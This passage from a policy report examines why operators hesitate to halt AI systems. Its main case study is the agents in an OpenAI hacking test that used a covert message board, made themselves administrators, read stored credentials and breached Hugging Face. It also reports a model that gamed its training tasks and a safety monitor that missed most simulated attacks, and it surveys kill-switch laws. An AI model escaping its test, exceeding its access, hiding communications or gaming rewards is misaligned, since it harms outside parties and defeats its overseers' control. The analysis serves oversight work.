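| 19 July | An alarm showed odd use of Artifactory credentials | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The decision on 27 June is the closest example here of staff being able to stop a test but not doing so. They knew which test was responsible, considered ending it, and advised against doing so. Two days later, agents ran their own commands inside Artifactory for the first time, and by late on 4 July they had made so many requests that it stopped working. Ending the test on 27 June could well have prevented both.

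It is less clear that stopping the run in June would have protected Hugging Face. The agents that escaped on 8 July used a different flaw, on a system that OpenAI had rebuilt and cleared of the old message board. Even if OpenAI had stopped the run in June, it might have fixed the obvious fault and started again, as it did in July. Stopping would have helped Hugging Face only if it had also led somebody to ask why agents in separate tests were talking to each other.

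OpenAI restarted testing early, on 7 July. It had removed the shared password and blocked the flaw it knew about, but agents were on the internet again within about a day. *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a critical commentary, calls the decision to carry on "utterly insane". That seems too strong if the managers thought they were dealing with one faulty server. But they knew that agents had made themselves administrators of that server, which is a good reason to keep a test shut for longer than two days.

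The managers who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board, or at least didn't grasp its importance. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days before. When WIRED asked why nobody had passed the discovery on, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

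During the break-in itself, OpenAI failed to detect what its agents were doing, so no one there can have decided to let them attack Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that someone had hacked it, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that the hackers were its own agents until 20 July.

Hugging Face had meanwhile stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. This fits the theory but hardly tests it, because the company bore the damage and gained nothing from the agents' work, so it had no reason to hesitate.

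Other developers besides OpenAI also failed to notice in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told a model to hack an imaginary company in a test, and that the model broke into a real company with a website of the same name. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies. Meta and Anthropic both traced the problem to a contractor that had wrongly given the models internet access.

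### Why the staff let it continue

OpenAI has given no reason for the advice of 27 June. Money is not an obvious reason, since ending a single test run would have meant a delay and some lost computing time, but would have been far cheaper than withdrawing a product.

A more likely reason is that the alarm looked like a normal result of the test. The tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Hackers do this, and so do agents in a hacking test. Suppose one hacking test in 100 becomes dangerous, and the alarm goes off in 95% of the dangerous tests but also in half of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the test is dangerous is about 1.9%. If the agents were filling in spreadsheets instead, and the alarm went off in 1% of harmless runs, that chance would be 49%, with the other figures unchanged.

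But besides the alarm, the responders had evidence that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, which wasn't part of the test. To treat this as normal, they must have either misjudged what the agents could do or thought somebody else would deal with it.

It is also unclear whether they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI uses the word "advised" and doesn't identify the person who took the advice. Its later plans include clarifying who may pause or end an activity in such an incident, which suggests that the rules were unclear in June. The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also all came at weekends, when a small on-call team would probably have had more trouble reaching a senior manager.

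The delay on 19 July is easier to measure. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, and by 15:59 they controlled the machine beneath their test environment. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. They may have spent those hours finding out which test was responsible, since OpenAI says that it stopped the runs shortly after investigating. But the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own network during the investigation, so it was an expensive time to wait. (OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes.)

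Cost seems to have mattered more before the incident. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article in Business Standard. The employees said no new security measures followed.

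They had asked for better monitoring, not a stop, so the executives didn't refuse to halt anything. But the exchange may explain more than the decision of 27 June does. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which an AI system reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already used such monitoring, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff. An operator in a hurry can avoid deciding whether to make a costly stop by not setting up the monitoring that would show one might be needed. This can happen unintentionally, and there is no evidence that OpenAI intended it.

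OpenAI disputes the wider criticism, saying that it takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same New York Times article. The account also cites employees who say that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make most day-to-day security decisions. If so, the people with the clearest authority to stop the June run may never have heard that a decision was needed.

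### What OpenAI stopped afterwards

Once the incident was public, OpenAI accepted much more expensive stops than the one its staff had advised against. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of any models derived from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company delayed its most advanced training runs.

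OpenAI also postponed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), although a different model led the attack. The same critical commentary says of the delay, "That one hurts a lot," and counts it among the signs that OpenAI was taking costly precautions.

These stops don't show that OpenAI would have accepted the same losses in June. The evidence of danger was far stronger by late July, which raised *p*. Publicity also raised *a*, the company's own share of the loss. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's sent a subpoena. Both changes push an operator towards stopping, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. A company that cared only about its reputation would have behaved in much the same way as one that had changed its mind about the danger.

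The shutdown was also less complete than OpenAI first thought. On 29 July, six days after it had reported the research models shut down, staff found and stopped another version that was still running. Newman had anticipated this problem in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, where he imagined that engineers trying to turn off every copy of GPT-4 might miss one running in an experimental service that nobody had catalogued. OpenAI had missed the leftover version even though it was willing to shut the models down. That version got little use, and OpenAI reports no harm from it.

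### Stops that did not last

Newman's own example of a reversed decision is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. It is only an analogy, because the board removed a chief executive rather than stopping an AI system. But the board had the authority to dismiss him, and the people around it stood to lose a great deal.

Senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and some expected to receive millions of dollars. With Altman gone, the deal would have collapsed. Newman also describes a rumour that three directors feared a fourth, Ilya Sutskever, would change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret. They didn't win over important colleagues beforehand or give a convincing explanation afterwards. Altman was back within days, and OpenAI remade the board with new members, according to the NZ Herald.

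The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Newman quotes, concluded from interviews with both sides that the dispute was about control of Altman and not the safety of any model, so this case doesn't prove that financial interests outweigh safety concerns. The lack of an explanation, which the commenter on Newman's essay blamed, may have mattered more than money. Directors who have to act in secret to keep a majority can't prepare anyone for the decision, so they are likely to face the greatest resistance just after making it.

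The failed attempt to remove Altman may also have made another one less likely. Tech Brew reported in 2026 that his allies now fill the board, and that an independent inquiry into the allegations behind his dismissal produced no written report. If that is right, the board can still formally remove the chief executive, but its members have less reason to do so and no public account of what went wrong last time.

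An operator can also restart a stopped system by accident, without any pressure to do so and despite strong reasons to keep it off. About a week after Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, staff accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay got stuck in a loop, repeating the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, until Microsoft took it down again.

### What stays out of the record

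The decision of 27 June became public because OpenAI's agents later attacked a company, which announced the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the advice to let the test run might have remained in an internal log. Any decision at another laboratory to end a similar test might also be recorded only internally, so these cases don't show whether OpenAI's staff were unusually reluctant to stop a test.

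Outside investigators have looked mainly at what the agents did. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The longer period includes 27 June, but explaining the advice given that day would also require asking the staff who gave it. In a letter to Altman that September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

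People who might add to the record may also have become more cautious. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the company's investigation of the incident. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, a research group that supplied two of the outside investigators. He said the company had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three say their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak", and employees who are afraid are less likely to tell anyone about a manager's refusal to stop a system.

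The government has disclosed even less about the Fable case than Anthropic has. The June directive remains unpublished, and Perez found no statement of its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier acknowledged the risks of such models but expressly did not authorise mandatory approval before release. Anthropic published its objections, but the officials who ordered the stop have not published the evidence they acted on, so outsiders cannot tell whether they prevented a serious attack or took a safe product away from its users for 19 days.

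## Legal texts and company rules: who may stop an AI and who bears the cost

The US government used an export-control order to bar foreigners from Fable because Congress had never passed a law for stopping AI systems. Such laws exist elsewhere but are rare. Of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stop requirement. His definition includes any public power to order a halt, any duty on private parties to carry one out, and any duty to build in the means of stopping a system.

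A law can make it expensive for a reluctant operator to keep an AI system running, or it can give the decision to someone else. Its effect depends on who may stop the system, what evidence they need, and what the penalty is for refusing. It also depends on who pays if the shutdown proves unnecessary and when the system may restart, because an operator will fight harder against an order that could ruin it financially.

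### The seven binding texts

The seven texts with a binding requirement are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez's total of forty includes thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. If those thirteen counted as one, the seven would make up 25% of the total instead of about 18%.

Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. California's law is about labelling AI output. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of learning about it, but everyone else can keep using the system. The Chinese regulations deal mainly with illegal content, but one that took effect in July 2026 requires providers of human-like chatbots to limit or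 stop the service if they discover a major security threat.

None of the thirteen chatbot statutes requires a company to end a conversation, even with a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. But Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid "any statement designed to discourage such user from taking a break". This ban probably covers some of the pleas that researchers recorded from companion chatbots when users tried to say goodbye.

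These are the main provisions for halting a system or withdrawing a model, along with the leading American proposal:

| Provision | Who must stop the system | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, article 93(1)(c) | The provider of a general-purpose model, if the European Commission requires it | The Commission finds it necessary |
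| Vietnam, article 12 | The developer or provider, on its own initiative or at a state agency's demand | A serious incident |
| Korea, article 60(3) | A developer, provider or user, if the head of any central agency requires it | Someone's life or body is in imminent danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A large AI company, if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it | A listed kind of incident has occurred |

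### Europe: the operator judges its own case

Under article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or policing, must include a stop mechanism that lets the people overseeing the system bring it to "a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't oblige them to use the mechanism, and no public authority can use it for them.

Article 26(5) requires an organisation to suspend use of its high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to consider the system a risk. But the organisation, which loses by stopping, decides whether it has such a reason. Newman worried that people in this position underestimate the danger.

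National regulators can order a system withdrawn or recalled. If the system breaks the rules, they first give the operator up to 15 working days to correct the fault or withdraw the system voluntarily. A firm that relabels or substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, though it may be badly placed to carry them out. The original company may still run the model, but it then owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access.

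Article 93(1)(c) allows the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earned all its revenue from one model would take in 3% of its annual turnover in eleven days, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it accept a long withdrawal. Most large companies have other products, so the fine is larger for them relative to the cost of withdrawing one model.

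Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when its risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are.

### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete of the national laws in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. An operator reluctant to stop the system could choose to fix it while it keeps running. But state agencies can require a suspension or recall whenever they find it necessary, without waiting for the operator to fail.

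Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The authorities can ask for them to stop sooner if they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. This exception is sensible, because halting a hospital's system could kill patients, but it also lets a reluctant operator dispute the order during an emergency. And since the government can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, a company that never installed one might claim that as good cause.

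Perez doubts that this power would be enough in a real emergency, because every agency holds it and no dedicated institution supports it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties. However, the minister must investigate first, and a system can be dangerous even if the company has not breached those duties.

Perez's survey doesn't include the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version required designers to make a weapon end an engagement, or ask its operator for further input, if it couldn't finish within the time and area its commander intended. This default applies even if the commander would rather not intervene. However, it only ends a single engagement and doesn't withdraw the weapon from service. The directive is also department policy, which the department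 can rewrite without Congress.

### The American proposals

In September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends controls and audits but contains nothing about halting an AI system. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The AI Kill Switch Act, which U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, goes much further. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a suspicious pattern of use, and shut the system down.

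The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before doing so, the secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
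- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- people lost control of the system

Only the first requires serious harm, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But strong evidence that an incident was about to happen wouldn't be enough.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue from the technology of a company that only just comes under the bill. But a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from the technology takes in more each day than the maximum fine, so it could lose more by shutting down than by paying, though shutting down would also save some running costs. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a fine.

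The bill would also require the company to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government to verify this through an audit, inspection or other technical evidence. The EU's act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. OpenAI accidentally left a research model running in July, which shows why such confirmation matters.

It's less clear whether the bill would have covered that model. The bill excludes events within structured testing. It also applies to companies that sell access to their AI systems, and a court might have to decide whether it extends to models that the company never released. The staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June probably would not have broken any duty under the bill.

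The bill doesn't provide compensation for a false stop, so the company and its customers would bear the whole cost. It also doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart. A company could be more reluctant to comply when it can't tell whether it will lose two days of revenue or two months.

Two failed California bills addressed questions that the House bill leaves open. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down. This would have made it harder for a company to raise its threshold once stopping became expensive. The PAUSE Act would have applied only to companion chatbots. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill therefore set both an automatic trigger for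 stopping and a condition for restarting, but it would have halted only one conversation and cost the company very little.

Feldgoise and colleagues point to several newer proposals, including a Senate bill, another House bill, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

### The case against broad government powers

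In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that lawmakers want kill switches but haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would decide, but it leaves the secretary a lot of freedom over what to shut off and when.

Its definition of lost control is especially wide, covering any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that might include a customer-service agent that starts granting refunds nobody approved. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over unapproved refunds. But the company would have to obey the order while contesting it. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the secretary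 didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

Officials could be too willing to stop an AI system. The secretary's department would lose almost nothing from a false stop, so by the earlier formula its threshold for stopping a system could fall close to zero, far below society's. Public opinion may also push officials toward stopping systems. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

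However, the regulators of Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX also had no revenue to lose, and they hesitated. Officials can be too quick or too slow to order a shutdown, depending on whether they expect more blame for the disaster or for the shutdown. The case against broad powers applies most strongly to the bill's wide definition of lost control, and much less to a power to stop a system that has already killed ten people.

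### Why Britain rejected a kill switch

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let ministers create "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or AI systems running in them, in a security or operational emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords.

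The UK government rejected the call for a kill switch, and the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Sobel's amendment, however, was about particular data centres and systems, which somebody can turn off even though nobody can turn off AI as a whole.

Supporters had already argued that the power was needed as a last resort. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. The same article argues that Britain must also rely less on foreign technology. A British minister could order a data centre in Britain to close, but would have much less power over a model running in America.

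The government hasn't ruled out every control. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that a week before the refusal, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

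Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to proposed powers that she says would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that didn't comply. Britain has no general-purpose models of its own, so she fears that regulation will delay its access to foreign ones. She cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

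The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, shares that fear. In December he told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). He was talking about AI laws in general, but the same fear could make a government reluctant to order a shutdown. A country that depends on a few foreign suppliers risks losing access to their models if it offends them, even though it earns nothing from those models. A week before Reynolds spoke, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). An international agreement would reduce the risk that developers favour countries with weaker rules.

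### If the company says no, can officials cut the power?

The June directive took effect within hours because Anthropic complied. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if a company refused, neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut off its electricity both quickly and lawfully. Court action is the realistic way to make an unwilling firm stop, and disconnecting it from the grid is at best a weak fallback.

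They describe cutting the power as the last of six steps:

1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel internet companies to cut the facility's connections.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts its electricity.

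Several of these steps can fail if a company is reluctant to act. A developer may refuse for commercial or legal reasons, and so may the operator of the data centre. A court could force the operator to comply, but that would take time. The fifth step involves many private companies, and a single missed connection could leave the system online. The legal powers to compel those companies are untested or badly suited to the task.

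Even a developer willing to stop an AI system may be unable to. In one of the paper's scenarios, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer controls neither the agent nor the machines, and the firm sees nothing wrong.

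Even with a valid order, officials would have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so many more sites could host it, and they are smaller and harder to identify. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues suggest that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They worry more about a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, where everyone would still be expected to follow the law. An operator's interests are also more likely to conflict with the public's in this case, because the danger may be great enough for society to want the system stopped but not great enough for the operator to want to stop it.

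According to the paper, current American proposals would do little about this because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Perez found that none of the binding instruments he surveyed covers the servers, chips or electricity supply that a running system depends on.

### What the companies promise

Perez found no company framework for advanced models that provides for halting a model already in use. In two of the three scenarios about competitors in its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed. Google DeepMind would withhold a model from release if the risk were unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

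These promises apply mostly before release, when stopping costs least, but Microsoft's general standard for AI, from 2022, covers systems in use. It requires developers to describe how to reverse an update or switch off a feature, and how long each would take to reach every user. If evidence shows a system is unfit for one of its purposes, they must stop advertising that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system. A team reluctant to discontinue it would presumably choose one of the first two.

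Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which goes beyond its written framework. Like an automatic trip at a reactor, such a procedure would shut a system down without waiting for an operator's decision. In the meantime, staff must pause an activity if they are still in doubt after 30 minutes, whereas the Davis-Besse reactor was allowed to keep running while doubts remained.

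This doesn't contradict Perez's finding, because it is a goal rather than a commitment and OpenAI hasn't added it to the framework he examined. The goal also came in response to an incident in an internal test, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that millions of people use.

An automatic shutdown also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. It would never have triggered a shutdown for those 20, however willing Anthropic was to stop.

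The software company MuleSoft sells customers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials that agents need. A customer that fears harm from an agent can therefore stop it without waiting for the model's developer, but may also be reluctant to do so if its business depends on the agent.

Companies also sometimes stop when no published rule requires it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in February it had undone part of the training of its Mythos Preview model, after finding that the model had learned to score well on tasks without properly doing them. In April it had frozen some of its training environments. It announced neither decision at the time. The written frameworks may therefore understate how often companies stop, but outsiders cannot count the times a company considered a similar delay and decided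 against it.

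## Which arrangements make a costly stop more likely to be used

In the worked example, the operator bears the whole $50 million cost of stopping but only 5% of the loss from a disaster. It therefore stops only if the chance of disaster exceeds 12.5%, although stopping is better for society above 0.625%. A better off switch won't close this gap, so either someone else has to make the decision, or the operator has to lose less by stopping or more by continuing.

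### Automatic trips

An automatic shutdown takes the decision away from whoever is on duty. A review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how sensors in a reactor trigger a system that inserts the control rods before the fuel passes its design limits, so nobody has to weigh the lost electricity first. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and its owner must notify the NRC, record the cause, and wait for permission to restart. No AI law prevents an early restart in this way.

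An automatic shutdown system reacts only to conditions its designers thought to measure. The Davis-Besse reactor also had such a system, but acid could eat through the reactor's lid without triggering it, because the lining held and conditions inside the vessel stayed normal.

According to a 2026 industry paper on the NRC's website, the main performance indicator also counts every unplanned trip against a plant, whether a person or the automatic system started the trip. An operator who sees trouble therefore gains nothing on this measure by waiting for the automatic system. But the plant scores best with no trips, which gives its managers some reason to argue for looser limits.

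Stock exchanges also use trips, with more mixed results. American exchanges adopted "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Before March 2020, the breakers had halted the market only once. That month they halted it four times in ten days, including one halt a second after the opening.

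The exchanges reviewed those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the trigger, and probably would have been fine without the halts. The exchanges were judging their own system, and Chen has no way to test what would have happened in March 2020 without it.

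China's experience was much worse. Its breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. It tripped on 4 January 2016, its first day, and again on 7 January, half an hour into the morning session. Late that evening the regulator suspended it, saying it had amplified the market's swings. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that the same breaker would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. The bulletin also attributes January's fall in share prices to the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

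Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how a circuit breaker can make a fall in prices worse. Investors don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell, so they sell faster as the trigger gets closer, which makes the halt more likely. This "magnet effect" broadly fits data on American share futures from 2013 to 2020, but a study of the Chinese market, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, found no such effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds.

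People who use or run an AI system might also react before a halt they can see coming. Customers could rush their work through, and staff who know that a tenth recorded incident will shut down a product may be slow to record it. These reactions are more likely when the limit is tight. American stock exchanges rejected a 5% trigger for trading halts because earlier triggers had been too low.

An automatic trip doesn't remove the operator's reluctance to stop if the operator chooses the limit. A company that would stop by hand only at a 12.5% chance of disaster has no reason to set its trip at 0.625%. Someone who would bear a larger share of the loss has to set the limit, or at least approve it.

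Gruetzemacher recommends breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, and thinks operators could install them now without much political difficulty. The paper generally advises against using breakers for the largest shutdowns, such as cutting off power across a country, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

### Permission that lapses

With a lapsing permission, the system stops unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Railways used a version of this rule long before they had radio. When a train broke down, its crew put small explosive charges on the track behind it to warn the next driver. If that driver heard a charge go off and then saw no signal, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal, as Perez found in a London archive. The Air Force's fail-safe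 bombers followed the same principle.

Many trains also brake automatically unless the driver keeps a pedal or handle pressed to signal alertness. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack and lost consciousness, but the weight of his legs held the pedal down, so the brake did not engage. The train derailed at high speed and seven people died.

Renewals in an office can become just as meaningless, because a manager who must approve a system every morning may soon do so without checking it.

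Nobody has yet run a large AI service this way. Nitzberg suggested it for chips, and Gruetzemacher extends it to robots, whose hardware would require regular authorisation from equipment under human control, so that software couldn't override the requirement. Perez notes that the scheme's value depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. An operator who renews its own permission still gains by continuing until the danger reaches 12.5%. But it would have to act to continue, which might weaken omission bias, and each renewal would leave a record with someone's name on it.

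A second problem is that permission can lapse by accident. If a chip needs permission every minute, it makes about 525,600 requests a year. Even if 99.999% of them get through, the system will halt by accident about five times a year. Halting only after three missed signals in a row would prevent nearly all of these halts if the failures were independent, though it would also let a dangerous system run for two more minutes. But a broken cable would block all three signals, so the operator would also need a backup route.

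### An independent official with fixed criteria

At American rocket ranges, a safety officer can destroy a rocket in flight. The officer works for the range, so the value of the rocket and its cargo isn't the officer's concern. Before the launch, analysts work out where debris could fall and draw limits on a map. If the rocket seems likely to cross one, the officer sends the destruct signal.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the range officer blew up its two boosters, which were still flying out of control. There was no longer a mission to save, so the case doesn't show whether an officer would be reluctant to end one. Many rockets now carry a computer that applies the safety limits itself, so an automatic system is replacing the officer's decision. The stop can still fail after a person or computer triggers it. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in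 April 2023, the explosives fired as planned, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

Medical trials depend more on judgment. When a participant falls ill, the investigator must report it to the company, which tells the regulator and an independent safety board. According to *Deployment Corrections*, either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review the recommendation. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused COVID-19 trials in this way, although the drug or vaccine may not have caused the illness. The arrangement can therefore work under commercial pressure, since these companies made costly stops while racing competitors. Restarting was slow, however. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

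An AI company could give a resident inspector the same power. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Perez notes that the plan concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle who could halt a system already in use.

Such an official would also have no agreed criteria for stopping a system, like the lines on the range officer's map, and would have to argue each case with a company that knows more about its system, as the NRC's staff did with FirstEnergy. Vague stop orders are also easier to challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every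 deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect.

### Authority at the front line

Chevron's policy had left a worker to halt a large refinery unit alone. California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, gives any employee the easier first step of recommending a shutdown and makes clear that the operator in charge of the unit can order one.

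On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull the Andon cord to call for a pause. A supervisor comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem quickly. Amazon borrowed the idea and lets customer-service agents withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. At both companies the pause is small and easy to reverse, which is probably a large part of why managers tolerate it.

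Neither arrangement helps if the workers misread the danger. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, but the staff blamed them on a familiar fault in the pipes, and toxic gas killed four workers.

People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has heard it. On London's Underground, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who may keep going to the next platform. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Employees who get no response to their warnings may stop giving them, or take them to a journalist.

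At an AI company, front-line authority would let an on-call engineer pause a test or a product without finding an executive. That authority would have removed any doubt about who could end OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June. But the engineer could still be blamed for a stop that proved unnecessary. Somani and colleagues recommend safeguards for employees who report dangers, and an engineer who stops a system would need similar protection.

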